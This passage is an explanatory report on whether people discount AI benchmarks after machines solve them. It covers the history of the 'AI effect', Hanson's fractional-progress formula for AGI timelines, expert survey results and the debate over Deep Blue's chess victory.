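# Retroactive devaluation of AI benchmarks and estimates of the distance to AGI

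## The claim that solved benchmarks are discounted

Researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems with each other or with people. Some benchmarks are also treated as signs of progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive tasks. Retroactive devaluation happens when people give such a benchmark less weight after a machine has succeeded at it. ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles, is a recent example. AI researcher François Chollet designed it in 2019 to test general fluid intelligence with novel problems that would resist memorisation. OpenAI's model o3 scored highly on it in December 2024. Within weeks, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper subtitled "OpenAI's o3 Is Not AGI", described the test's limitations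 and proposed a replacement that might take place in a simulated universe unlike our own.

One argument treats such episodes as a pattern and draws a conclusion from it about timelines, that is, estimates of when AGI will arrive:

1. Before any system passes a given test, people treat passing it as evidence of general intelligence.
2. After a system passes, they withdraw that weight.
3. They keep full weight on the tests that systems still fail.
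4. They therefore underrate the ground AI has covered and overrate the ground left, so AGI looks further away than it is.

Many people have given a test this kind of weight in advance, though some test-makers promised less than their readers remember. *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, by the AI-risk writer Yudkowsky (2017), recalls that some people once expected a computer chess champion to require progress towards AGI, and that others expected success at the board game Go only near the end. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, were more careful. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) quotes them as saying that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on "closed-ended, verifiable questions" and knowledge of cutting-edge science. That claim can still be true if a system does well on the exam and turns out not to be a general intelligence.

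The best-described step is the one in which people stop giving weight to a benchmark after it is solved. *Toward Better AI Milestones*, a blog essay, describes a loop in which people set a test, a machine passes it, everyone agrees that the test never required intelligence, and the search for a test starts again amid complaints about moving goalposts. The essay suggests that this happens because people think of intelligence as mysterious, so once they can see how a machine solved a problem, they decide that the problem didn't require intelligence.

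Some arguments for long timelines illustrate the uneven treatment of failed tests. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, an April 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes among its reasons that AI can't yet replace human translators and that progress on self-driving cars has been dismal. *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026) is a Chinese article about GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to real office work, and 59.3% on a test of complex professional tasks. The article argues that brilliant results in closed exams are nothing new, and that the failures in long, vaguely specified work are what count. That may well be right, but we don't yet know how people will regard AutomationBench once a system scores 97% on it.

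Even if the argument describes people's behaviour accurately, its conclusion holds only if the weight they gave the test beforehand was about right, or at least closer to right than the weight they gave it afterwards. If chess never needed general intelligence, dropping it from the evidence corrects an old mistake. *Summits and Goalposts*, an essay on this problem, uses the mountaineering term "false summit" for the innocent case, in which a capability looked sufficient for intelligence or understanding before it was achieved but no longer does.

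The claim is also vague about who "people" are. Chollet built ARC-AGI, and other researchers wrote the paper that found it inadequate, so neither need have been inconsistent. The charge of inconsistency applies to an individual who did both, or to a field whose overall estimate of the distance to AGI changes depending on who is speaking. *The Benchmark Trap* argues that many established benchmarks fail to measure what their makers claim, and blames commercial and political motives for the overselling. Someone who held that view before a system passed the test can discount the result without being inconsistent.

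### Devaluing a success, moving the finish line, denying intelligence

Complaints about goalposts tend to conflate reactions that affect a forecast differently. Devaluing a past success lowers the estimate of progress so far but leaves the criterion for AGI unchanged. Moving the goalposts means replacing a criterion that has been passed with a harder one, which increases the total progress required without reducing the credit for past successes. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, describes such a shift to Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, saying that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, or else want to know whether the system is conscious or has a soul. Criteria can also move the other way. Musser writes that the field used to redraw the boundary between machine and human after each advance to keep the two apart, and that the leading AI companies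 are now trying to erase it.

Denying that a system is intelligent at all is a separate matter. After IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the philosopher John Searle said that Watson didn't know it had won, and that IBM had invented "an ingenious program, not a computer that can think". A person can believe this about every machine that will ever exist and still expect machines to do all human work by 2030, because the belief is about what goes on inside a system and not about what it can do. The denial affects a timeline only if the forecaster's definition of AGI includes understanding or consciousness. Otherwise, only devaluation and moved goalposts bear on timelines, so a quotation from a sceptic is evidence for the argument only if it's clear which of the three the sceptic was doing.

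A few critics reject AGI as a goal, so on their view there is no distance to it that could be misjudged. Hanna and Bender (2025), in *The Myth of AGI*, call AGI a vague term whose definitions mainly suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it.

### Where the observation comes from

The tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it is called the AI effect. Statements of the idea have often been misquoted. *Quote* (O'Toole, 2024), a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, sorts out the misquotations and dates the statements. The earliest is from 1971, when the British AI researcher Donald Michie credited Bertram Raphael with defining AI as a collective name for problems that "we do not yet know how to solve properly by computer".

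The best-known version of this claim comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, who dated it to about 1970. People usually quote it as "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", but Tesler wrote in *CV*, a page on his personal website, that his actual words were "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter printed the altered form in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and it became the common one. Tesler explained that many people define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence, so they conclude that whatever a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

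Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI, wrote that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, a chorus of critics replied "but that's not thinking". Writers often cite the line from the 2004 edition of her *Machines Who Think*, but O'Toole dates it to 1979. The roboticist Rodney Brooks similarly said in *Wired* in 2002 that once people understand a system, they regard it as just computation.

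The evidence is weaker that John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said "As soon as it works, no one calls it AI anymore". Well-known books by Nick Bostrom, Melanie Mitchell and Mustafa Suleyman include the line, but all three rely on a 2012 editorial by Vardi in *Artificial Intelligence*. The earliest attribution O'Toole could find is from October 2011, when the computer scientist Bertrand Meyer credited McCarthy with the line after McCarthy's death. Vardi reports that McCarthy himself was dismissive of the chess computer Deep Blue because it won by sheer computing power rather than anything like a player's understanding of the game.

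These sayings describe two kinds of change. McCarthy's supposed line and some anonymous quips from the 1980s, such as "If it's useful, it isn't AI", are about the name of a research field. O'Toole gives the example of programs that factor polynomials and do calculus, which began as AI and ended up as a branch of algorithm design. Such relabeling needn't affect a forecast, since a forecaster can file calculus programs under mathematics and still count them as progress. Tesler and McCorduck were describing a change in what people take intelligence to be, and the argument about timelines depends on their observation.

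Hofstadter had already connected that change with the distance to AI. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he remarks that if intelligence is the ability to do symbolic integration, AI already exists, because programs outdo the best people at it in most cases. If intelligence involves learning, creativity, emotional responses and a sense of self, he says, "there is a long road ahead". He also writes that each step towards AI seems merely to reveal "what real intelligence is not". He was not accusing anyone of a forecasting error. Decades later, Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* credits him with a more pointed claim, that people redefine "real intelligence" and downgrade newly mechanised tasks to preserve humanity's distinction.

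Yudkowsky came closer to this argument in a 2017 essay. The essay mentions the "old trope" that a thing ceases to be AI once somebody has done it, and the complaint from technology enthusiasts that this is unfair. It defends the trope on the grounds that people are unsure how much thinking a task requires, so the first impressive tasks machines manage will tend to be those whose requirements people most overestimated. People therefore learn more about the task than about the machine from an early success. But the essay also describes what leading researchers say would convince them that AGI is imminent. One condition is that an AI should impress them in respects that "still feel magical", as opposed to the parts they know how to engineer. Researchers who judge by that standard give no credit for solved parts, and AGI will look remote to them until almost nothing is left unsolved. This is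 most of the argument, though Yudkowsky presents it as one of several reasons why no agreed warning sign will ever appear, and he doesn't offer a corrected date for AGI.

*The AI Progress Paradox*, another blog essay, says that people's idea of human-level AI expands as AI overcomes challenges, so the finish line "appears to recede almost as quickly as our motion toward it". The essay attributes this to learning, because people can see the full size of a problem like AGI or curing cancer only after they have solved some of it. It therefore agrees that people discount solved benchmarks, but not that they are wrong to do so.

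### What a score is evidence of

A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. Saturation is common enough that Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied it systematically in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) calls for new benchmarks that can measure performance above the human level. Retiring a saturated benchmark is different from devaluing it, because people can stop using a benchmark and still accept that the progress it measured was real.

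To devalue a benchmark retroactively is to lower one's estimate of its construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, after seeing the result. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), which reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, explains that a model that does well on a benchmark with high construct validity for "intelligence" is in some sense intelligent, whereas a high score on a benchmark with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

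Discounting a benchmark after it is solved could be correct either because the test never measured the ability or because it stopped doing so once developers began to aim at it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attributes much of the trouble with benchmarks to the second process, a variant of Goodhart's law (a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure). For instance, test questions can leak into the data from which a model learns. The review cites a finding that GPT-4 correctly guessed missing answer options in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, 57% of the time, which is hard to do without having seen the questions. In such a case, it was reasonable to trust the test at first, but the high score should still be discounted.

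*Pathways to AGI* (2026) treats benchmark performance as probably necessary but insufficient evidence for AGI, because benchmarks mostly measure competence in "closed worlds" while AGI implies an ability to cope with an open one. This position avoids much of the dispute over solved benchmarks. Someone who takes it before a benchmark is solved can consistently say afterwards that AGI hasn't arrived, but has to acknowledge some progress, because the system has met one more necessary condition.

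### Which finish line

The remaining distance depends on how AGI is defined, and the term's meaning has been unsettled from the start. The physicist Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997, but few people noticed. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed it again a few years later as a book title. According to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), the book's contributors wanted a new name because people had been calling everything AI, even spam filters. This is nearly the reverse of the AI effect, and it is hard to reconcile with Scientific American's account that the concept of AGI emerged because people kept raising the bar.

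In its 2018 charter, OpenAI reserves the term for "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most work of economic value. This definition doesn't require consciousness or humanlike thinking. Legg now speaks of "minimal AGI", an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg, requires the full range of human cognitive abilities, including what the most gifted people have achieved. A system that could do whatever an ordinary person does at a desk, but never came up with an original scientific theory, could meet Legg's standard and fall well short of Hassabis's.

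According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), from the organisation that now runs the ARC-AGI tests, AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". The test designers respond to each success with a new test, and because they announced this policy in advance, it's hard to accuse them of moving the goalposts. But nobody can count the tasks that remain to be invented, so forecasters can't use this definition to measure how far away AGI is, even though it would let them recognise AGI once it arrived.

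Agüera y Arcas and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued in 2023 that language models had already achieved AGI, because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. In Musser's article, Agüera y Arcas distinguishes generality from skill. He says a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general though barely articulate. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need to take in the entire internet to learn.

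When OpenAI released Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, welcomed reporters to "the AGI era", and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither statement specified a definition, a test or a threshold. A year earlier, an agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft had provided for an expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI. Huxiu reports that when Brockman was asked whether he was now declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer had any bearing on the Microsoft agreement and had become more of a mission-level, spiritual concept.

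## How discounting past progress lengthens a timeline

A forecaster needs a rule for converting a judgement about past progress into the number of years left until AGI. The economist Robin Hanson used a very simple rule in his 2012 blog post *AI Progress Estimate*. He estimated what share of the distance to human-level ability a field had covered over the previous 20 years (a fractional progress estimate) and assumed that the field would keep moving at the same speed.

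If a field covers a fraction f of the distance in t years, the whole distance takes t/f years at that rate. Since t of those years have passed, the time left is t/f − t.

Hanson, who worked in AI research from 1985 to 1993, guessed that the probability-related areas he knew best had come 5 to 10% of the way in 20 years, without noticeable acceleration. A few other veterans he asked at a conference roughly agreed. The formula gives 20/0.05 − 20, or 380 years remaining, at 5% and 180 years at 10%. The two estimates differ by 200 years, though few people could say with confidence which percentage was right for their field.

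### The arithmetic of a discount

Hanson doesn't consider what happens to the formula if experts have discounted past successes, and the later surveys that borrowed his method don't cover it either. The derivation below is therefore original to this report.

The formula is equivalent to t × (distance left ÷ distance covered). Suppose the total distance to AGI is 100 units and AI has covered 50 of them in 20 years, so f is 0.5. The speed is 2.5 units a year, and the correct estimate is another 20 years. If a forecaster discounts past successes by half (d = 0.5), the same 20 years count for only 25 units, and the estimated speed falls to 1.25 units a year. How much the timeline changes depends on whether and how the forecaster also adjusts the distance left.

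| What the forecaster does | Ground covered | Ground left | Speed per year | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives full credit | 50 | 50 | 2.5 | 20 |
| Halves the past, holds the total at 100 | 25 | 75 | 1.25 | 60 |
| Halves the past, holds the ground left at 50 | 25 | 50 | 1.25 | 40 |
| Halves past and future alike | 25 | 25 | 1.25 | 20 |
| Gives full credit, adds new requirements worth ten years | 50 | 75 | 2.5 | 30 |

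Someone gets the 60-year estimate by deciding that chess never showed reasoning and putting reasoning back on the list of things AI still has to do. This increases the remaining work and lowers the estimated rate at which AI will complete it, because AI is credited with less progress over the same period. If t is the time elapsed, f is the fraction of the work originally counted as done, and d is the fraction of that progress later discounted, the time left is t/((1 − d)f) − t.

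A forecaster gets the 40-year answer by discounting the solved tests but not the unsolved ones. This follows the third step of the argument literally, and it divides the true answer by 1 − d. A forecaster who values all benchmarks, solved and unsolved, at half of what people supposed gets 20 years again, because the two reductions cancel. Moving the goalposts doesn't change the estimated speed and only adds the time needed to meet the new requirements.

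More generally, a forecaster who discounts past progress by d and the remaining ground by e multiplies the true answer by (1 − e)/(1 − d). The discounts therefore bias the estimate only if they are unequal. They can also shorten the timeline. An enthusiast who keeps full credit for solved tests, but decides that half of what AI still can't do was never needed for AGI, will expect AGI in 10 years.

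If the solved tests deserved only half their original credit and the unsolved ones deserved all of theirs, then the correct estimate is 40 years rather than 20.

The size of the error also depends on how far AI has progressed. If AI has covered 5% of the distance to AGI in 20 years, the true remaining time is 380 years. A forecaster who discounts half of that progress gets 780 years by holding the total distance fixed and 760 by holding the remaining distance fixed, so the choice makes little difference. If AI has covered 90% in 20 years, the true remaining time is about two years. The same discount then gives 24 years with the total fixed, but a little over four with the remaining distance fixed. Treating solved problems as unsolved would therefore cause the largest relative error when AGI was close.

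A forecaster can also avoid most of the bias by using an independent measurement of speed. If the forecaster in the table halves past credit but this measured speed is 2.5 units a year, the estimate is 30 years instead of 60 when the total is held fixed, and the correct 20 when the remaining distance is held fixed.

### What experts answered

Hanson kept asking experts he met at conferences and private events his question, and added their answers to the post until 2017. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning, Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation and Claire Cardie 20% for natural language processing. Wendy Hall thought computer-assisted training had come less than 1% of the way. Boi Faltings said that programs had passed human ability in constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of conditions) 20 years earlier.

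AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, later repeated the exercise with a larger group. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the researchers contacted 1,634 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and that 352 of them (21%) responded. Each got a random subset of the questions. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the question on fractional progress asked people to consider where their own area was when they started, where it was at the time of the survey, and where it would need to be for software to have roughly human-level abilities at the tasks studied. They then gave the share of the distance from the first point to the last that the area had covered. The survey therefore measured an area's progress over each person's own career, whereas Hanson had used a fixed 20 years.

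AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, written mainly by Asya Bergal in 2020, applied Hanson's formula to both sets of answers and counted the years from 2020.

| Group | Answers | Median years left from 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson's informal survey | about 15 | 372 |
| 2016 survey, all usable answers | 107 | 36 |
| 2016 survey, 20 or more years in the subfield | 8 | 142 |
| 2016 survey, 10 or more years | 38 | 86 |
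| 2016 survey, under 10 years | 69 | 24 |

The two overall results differ by a factor of ten. Hanson's number comes from a small group of people he happened to meet, and it is sensitive to how much credit they gave past work. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists five people who answered exactly 5%, and the median falls among them. If those five had unconsciously given past work half the credit it deserved, correcting their answers to 10% would lower the median from 372 years to 175.

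Nobody can tell from Hanson's survey whether the experts discounted past progress. Hanson asked about each field as people had conceived it 20 years earlier, so that experts couldn't look back and pick out the areas that had made great progress. But this left the meaning of "human level" open, and each expert judged that with two decades of hindsight. To detect retroactive devaluation, somebody would have had to ask the same people in 1992 how much progress a given result would represent, and ask again after it was achieved.

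### Leaving out finished subfields

AI Impacts analyzed 107 of the 111 answers in the 2016 data. It excluded four people who said that their subfield had made 100% or more of the progress needed, because the analysis was about subfields that still had some way to go.

Those four belong at the bottom of the list, with zero years left. Putting them back would move the median down two places, so leaving them out lengthens the estimate slightly. Hanson's survey also contains two answers that put a subfield past human level. The published median of 372 years includes both, and without them it would be 374.

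The exclusion hardly matters in these data, but it would matter more as more subfields finished. Suppose five subfields are forecast to reach human level in 5, 10, 20, 40 and 80 years, a median of 20. Ten years later, if the forecasts have held, two subfields have finished and the others have 10, 30 and 70 years to go. The median of all five is now 10 years, but the median of the three unfinished ones is 30. An analyst who drops finished subfields would report that human-level AI had gone from 20 years away to 30.

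Discounting past progress can lengthen a timeline even if nobody changes their mind about what intelligence is. People only need to stop counting problems once they are solved. Surveys could leave out solved problems even if no analyst chose to exclude them, since researchers tend to leave areas where little remains to be done, and a survey of their current subfields would then miss those areas.

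Excluding the finished subfields could be justified if AGI requires every subfield, because the date then depends only on the slowest one. But a forecaster who believes this should use the estimate for the slowest subfield rather than the median of the unfinished ones.

### Why veterans see a longer road

Answers from people with at least 20 years in their subfield imply 142 years, compared with 24 years for people with under 10 years' experience. Hanson had suggested to AI Impacts that experience might explain why his survey gave longer times. The difference supports his suggestion, although the more experienced group had only eight people.

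One of the two explanations AI Impacts offers is that most of the progress happened recently. Experts who agree on the facts can then produce different forecasts. Suppose a field began at 0 twenty years ago, had reached 5 five years ago and is at 15 today, with human level at 100. A veteran who has seen all 20 years reports 15% progress, which implies another 113 years. A newcomer who arrived five years ago has seen the field cover 10 of the remaining 95 units, which implies about 43 more years. The forecasts differ only because the formula averages over periods of different lengths.

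The other explanation is that newer researchers overrate the progress they've seen. Hanson favours something close to this. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, recorded in September 2019, he recalls that people in the 1960s thought a machine that could play chess could do anything, because they didn't appreciate the range of problems intelligence has to handle. He says someone with long experience can look at AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and list the assumptions that made the problem easier.

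That skill is real, but a biased person would discount a success in exactly the same way, so it matters whether veterans apply the skill evenly. An expert who can list the ways Go is easier than life should be equally ready to ask whether an unsolved problem is less important than it looks, but Hanson's remarks cover only Go, the solved problem. A third possible explanation, then, is that veterans have seen AI reach more milestones and have had more chances to discount them.

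The available figures aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations. A useful test would be to compare only the veterans and newcomers who reported steady progress. If acceleration fully explains the difference, the two groups should agree, and any remaining gap would have to come from better or worse judgement or the small sample.

Hanson has another reason for trusting fractional estimates over direct forecasts. He thinks people reason abstractly about AI in general and neglect messy details, whereas an expert asked about 20 years of work on particular problems remembers the remaining obstacles. If he is right, the fractional question should yield later dates than the direct one, but in the 2016 survey the dates were the same. Respondents were asked directly when there would be an even chance of machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their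 median answer also came to 2056. Hanson could reply that most of them lacked the experience his argument requires.

### Constant speed

The formula assumes that a field will keep moving at its average past speed. Many of the experts who supplied the numbers doubted that their field was moving steadily. In the 2016 survey, 67% said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the area. Among the nine people in Hanson's survey whose views AI Impacts recorded, four saw acceleration, three saw none and two saw a slowdown. The extrapolated dates are too late if acceleration continues, but if the recent burst was unusual, the veterans' average over a longer period may be the better guide.

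In *The Age of Em*, his 2016 book about a future economy of emulated human brains, Hanson wrote that AI progress was not accelerating. *AI Phase Change*, a 2016 blog post, calls this one of the book's weakest claims. It discusses J. Storrs Hall's idea that AI progress sped up about a decade earlier, when the work shifted from universities to industry. According to the post, AI probably did begin to affect people faster around then, but it is less certain that AI began to approach human intelligence faster.

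The past speed of progress also depended on the resources put into research. Reviewing Hanson's book in *Book Review* (2016), the blogger Scott Alexander argued that progress should speed up because the future will have a bigger economy, better supporting technology and more money for AI. Hanson answered that extra funding buys much less than a proportionate increase in progress. Alexander found that the study Hanson cited for this was about government spending on agricultural research, though *AGI Timelines* (2016), a response to the review, points out that Hanson also cites a study of research spending in 30 countries.

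In the 2016 survey, AI Impacts asked AI researchers how much less progress there would have been over the past decade with half the funding. The median answer was 40% less, compared with 50% if progress were strictly proportionate to funding. So these researchers agreed with Hanson that halving funding would cut progress by less than half, but they thought money mattered a good deal more than Hanson suggests.

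Survey respondents also thought that hardware mattered. The survey question stated that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 20 in ten years and asked how much progress there would have been if it had fallen by a factor of only 5. The median answer was half as much. A familiar objection to Hanson's estimate is that a twentyfold fall every decade for 372 years comes to a factor of about 10^48, far beyond known physical limits. If costs stop falling long before that, progress may slow, and AI could take even longer. If they somehow did fall that far, it's hard to believe that researchers with such machines would still be short of human level. Either way, 372 years doesn't describe business as usual. Over 36 years, the same trend gives a factor of roughly 50,000, which is a much more plausible assumption.

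Hanson doesn't regard calendar time as the fundamental measure. *Researcher Returns Diminish* restates the distance to human-level ability in a typical subfield as two to four centuries at past rates, then converts three centuries into twenty doublings of the world economy, at one every fifteen years. By that measure, AI would arrive sooner if the economy grew faster. Hanson also told AI Impacts that past experience stops being relevant if the regime (the kinds of problems, tools, people and incentives involved) changes.

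Newer measurements suggest that AI progress has sped up. The evaluation group METR tracks the time horizon of AI systems, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that a system completes at a given success rate. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time of the 50% horizon at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead had reduced their estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, partly because METR had revised its measurements and partly because new models kept up the fast trend. Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that nearly everyone except the leaders of AI companies had underestimated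 progress.

These figures show that a forecaster who averaged over 20 years would have missed a large change in at least one important area. They cover mostly software tasks, so they don't show whether all of Hanson's subfields sped up.

### A single scale

Estimating what fraction of the distance has been covered requires a scale, and the choice of scale can affect the timeline more than any discount. Suppose a system can handle tasks that take a person one hour, the goal is 1,024-hour tasks, and the task length it can handle doubles every year. The system will reach the goal in ten years. After five years, it can handle 32-hour tasks. It has then covered 3% of the distance in hours, so Hanson's formula gives another 160 years. If distance is measured in doublings instead, the system is halfway there, and the formula correctly gives another five years.

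An expert who says AI is "5%" of the way to AGI hasn't said whether the scale is linear or logarithmic. If experts judge progress on a linear scale but it happens in doublings, they will give low fractions until shortly before the end, even if they never devalue past progress. Benchmark scores don't settle which scale to use because they lack natural units, and *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* advises against using them to describe progress as a fraction of the way to AGI.

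Even forecasters who count in doublings have to decide what endpoint to use. By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead saw this as a serious weakness of their own model, which used time horizons to predict when AI would take over coding at the leading companies. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they say it's unclear what time horizon would be enough, or whether any finite one would, and that people disagree strongly about how much growth will speed up. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI accelerates software engineers' work.

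The estimate also depends on how subfields are combined. Both surveys asked about separate subfields. To get a date for AI as a whole, AI Impacts assumed that human-level AI arrives when the median subfield reaches human level. Hanson expects it to take longer, because he thinks a broadly capable system needs most of the subfields. *AGI Timelines* objects that this depends on what a subfield is. If subfields are sets of tasks, such as vision and language, the median is reasonable and the slow ones may matter even more. If they are competing approaches to building intelligence, one good approach can make the others obsolete, and progress in those others doesn't help predict when AI will arrive. The post gives the example of genetic algorithms, which were losing out to neural networks. It puts the chance that Hanson is basically right about timing at perhaps 15%, given his assumptions about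 brain emulation.

Later results have let critics check individual answers. In the discussion under Jotto999's *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), one commenter went back to the oldest entries in Hanson's survey. Mitchell had estimated 5% progress in 20 years on analogical reasoning, which she had studied with puzzles about strings of letters (if "abc" changes to "abd", what should "ijk" change to?). The commenter tried ten such puzzles on a language model of the time, which got nine right. That result within a decade is inconsistent with a linear extrapolation from 5%. But it refutes her estimate only if the puzzles still count as a measure of analogical reasoning now that a machine can solve them, and someone who says they don't can still accept the 5% figure.

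Hanson has since given an earlier date than his survey implies. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, a collection of expert answers from the period of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, he gives a median of about 2150 for human-level AI and is fairly sure that it won't come within thirty years. He recalls that impressive demonstrations in 1983 convinced him that AI must be close, so he left graduate school for Silicon Valley, and he says that similar demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950. He concludes that people are "quite bad at judging distances in this terrain". That is a good reason to distrust excitement about a new demonstration, and an equally good reason to distrust an expert's estimate that a field has come 5% of the way.

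## Chess and Go

Discounting a test once a machine has passed it seems most reasonable for chess, because the machine that beat the world champion could do almost nothing else. Go came next, and a different kind of program won.

### What people expected of a chess machine

According to a 1983 book by Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck, the young AI researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believed that anyone who grasped "the essence of great chess playing" would have reached the core of human intellectual behaviour. They thought that a few principles lay behind all intelligent behaviour, so they could isolate those principles in chess as easily as anywhere and then apply them elsewhere. Muehlhauser (2016), who quotes the book in a study of past AI forecasts for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, suggests that this belief partly explains the optimism of the period, when some researchers expected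 general AI within a couple of decades. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty years for a computer to beat the champion.

The researchers assumed that understanding how people play great chess would reveal general principles of thought. They also assumed that no machine could play great chess without those principles. Deep Blue disproved the second assumption but didn't test the first, because its designers weren't trying to reproduce human chess thinking.

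Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, foresaw the dispute in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, first presented in 1949. He wrote that people generally consider skilful chess to require thinking, so programming a computer to play it would force them either to admit that thinking can be mechanised or to "further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

Hofstadter's prediction was easier to test. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he speculates that any program able to beat everyone at chess will have general intelligence and be as temperamental as people. When asked for a game, it might reply, "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Davis recalls in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach* that this seemed far-fetched even in 1979, though he allows that hindsight may be affecting his memory.

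### How Deep Blue chose a move

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5 in a six-game match in May 1997. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001), a paper by three of the machine's builders, describes how it worked.

The program searched a tree of its own legal moves, the possible replies to each, the answers to those replies and so on. A master processor searched the top of the tree and sent the positions it reached to 29 other processors, which searched a few levels further. Then 480 custom-built chess chips took over. They usually looked another four or five half-moves ahead (a half-move is one player's move) and followed up threats such as checks until the position was quiet enough to score.

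A chip scored a position by adding up values for the patterns it detected, out of about 8,000 it could recognise. The simplest patterns were particular pieces on particular squares. Others were much more elaborate. The value of the rooks on a file (a column of the board), for instance, depended on whether pawns blocked them, which enemy pieces guarded the far end and how central the file was. The program then worked back up the tree, assuming that each player would choose the best move available, and picked the move that led to the best score. To save time, it skipped continuations that could no longer affect the choice.

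In the longer searches of the 1997 match, Deep Blue examined an average of 126 million positions per second. A three-minute search covered all continuations to a depth of about 12 half-moves. A line of play gained "credit" each time a player had only one or two reasonable moves, and the program searched lines with enough credit more deeply. In tests of a smaller version, the deepest lines reached an estimated 40 half-moves. The term "brute force", often applied to Deep Blue, leaves out both this selective search and the chess knowledge in the scoring.

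Almost all of that knowledge came from people. In slides for the Hot Chips conference, the designers say they aimed to include every evaluation term found in chess books, plus others to cover every known weakness of chess computers. They set most of the values by hand. According to Campbell and his colleagues, an automatic method tuned only the values for the pawns that shelter a king, and the team spent most of the time between the 1996 and 1997 matches on the scoring function. Grandmasters prepared about 4,000 opening positions by hand.

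Deep Blue's success didn't carry over to other problems. Its knowledge of rooks and pawns was useless outside chess, and its chess patterns were wired into its chips, so even adding one would have required a new chip. The search method was more portable, but it needed exact rules, a way to score unfinished games and a manageable number of moves to consider. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* page quotes McCarthy as noting that chess programs rely on the "limited effective branching" of the tree of moves.

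### Good and bad reasons for the discount

People began discounting chess before Deep Blue had won a match. In the opening game of Kasparov's first match against it, in February 1996, the computer gave up a pawn, and he sensed "a new kind of intelligence", as he recounts in Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*. He later learned that the computer had calculated that it would win the pawn back after six moves. This reassured him, and he went on to win the match 4–2.

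Hofstadter withdrew his view of chess that same month. "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't", he says in The Spokesman-Review's *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, adding that one can bypass deep thinking in chess just as one can fly without flapping one's wings. He had once ranked chess with musical composition and literature, but now he said that music and writing require a soul, and that it would be terrible if a computer produced them at an artistic level. As the argument about timelines describes, he was discounting a test that machines were about to pass while still relying on tests they failed. But he did so openly and with good reason, because Deep Blue was not the kind of program he had predicted would win.

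Some reasons for discounting Deep Blue's win were better than others. McDermott (1997), in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, agreed that Deep Blue was unintelligent, because it was so narrow that it couldn't recognise a chess piece or discuss the game it had just won. But he rejected the popular complaint that it only searched "blindly", arguing that any real explanation of intelligence will break it down into unintelligent steps. A grandmaster may be comparing the position with 10,000 others from memory, which feels like insight only because the comparisons are unconscious. McDermott also used Hofstadter's image to argue the opposite point, that denying that Deep Blue thinks about chess makes no more sense than denying that airplanes fly on the grounds that their wings don't flap.

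Kasparov seems to have been relieved because he saw how the program worked, but seeing that would make any program less impressive, however general. A program's narrowness is a better reason for a forecaster to discount its result. A method that works on every problem brings AGI closer even if it consists of blind calculation.

### What a solution reveals about a problem

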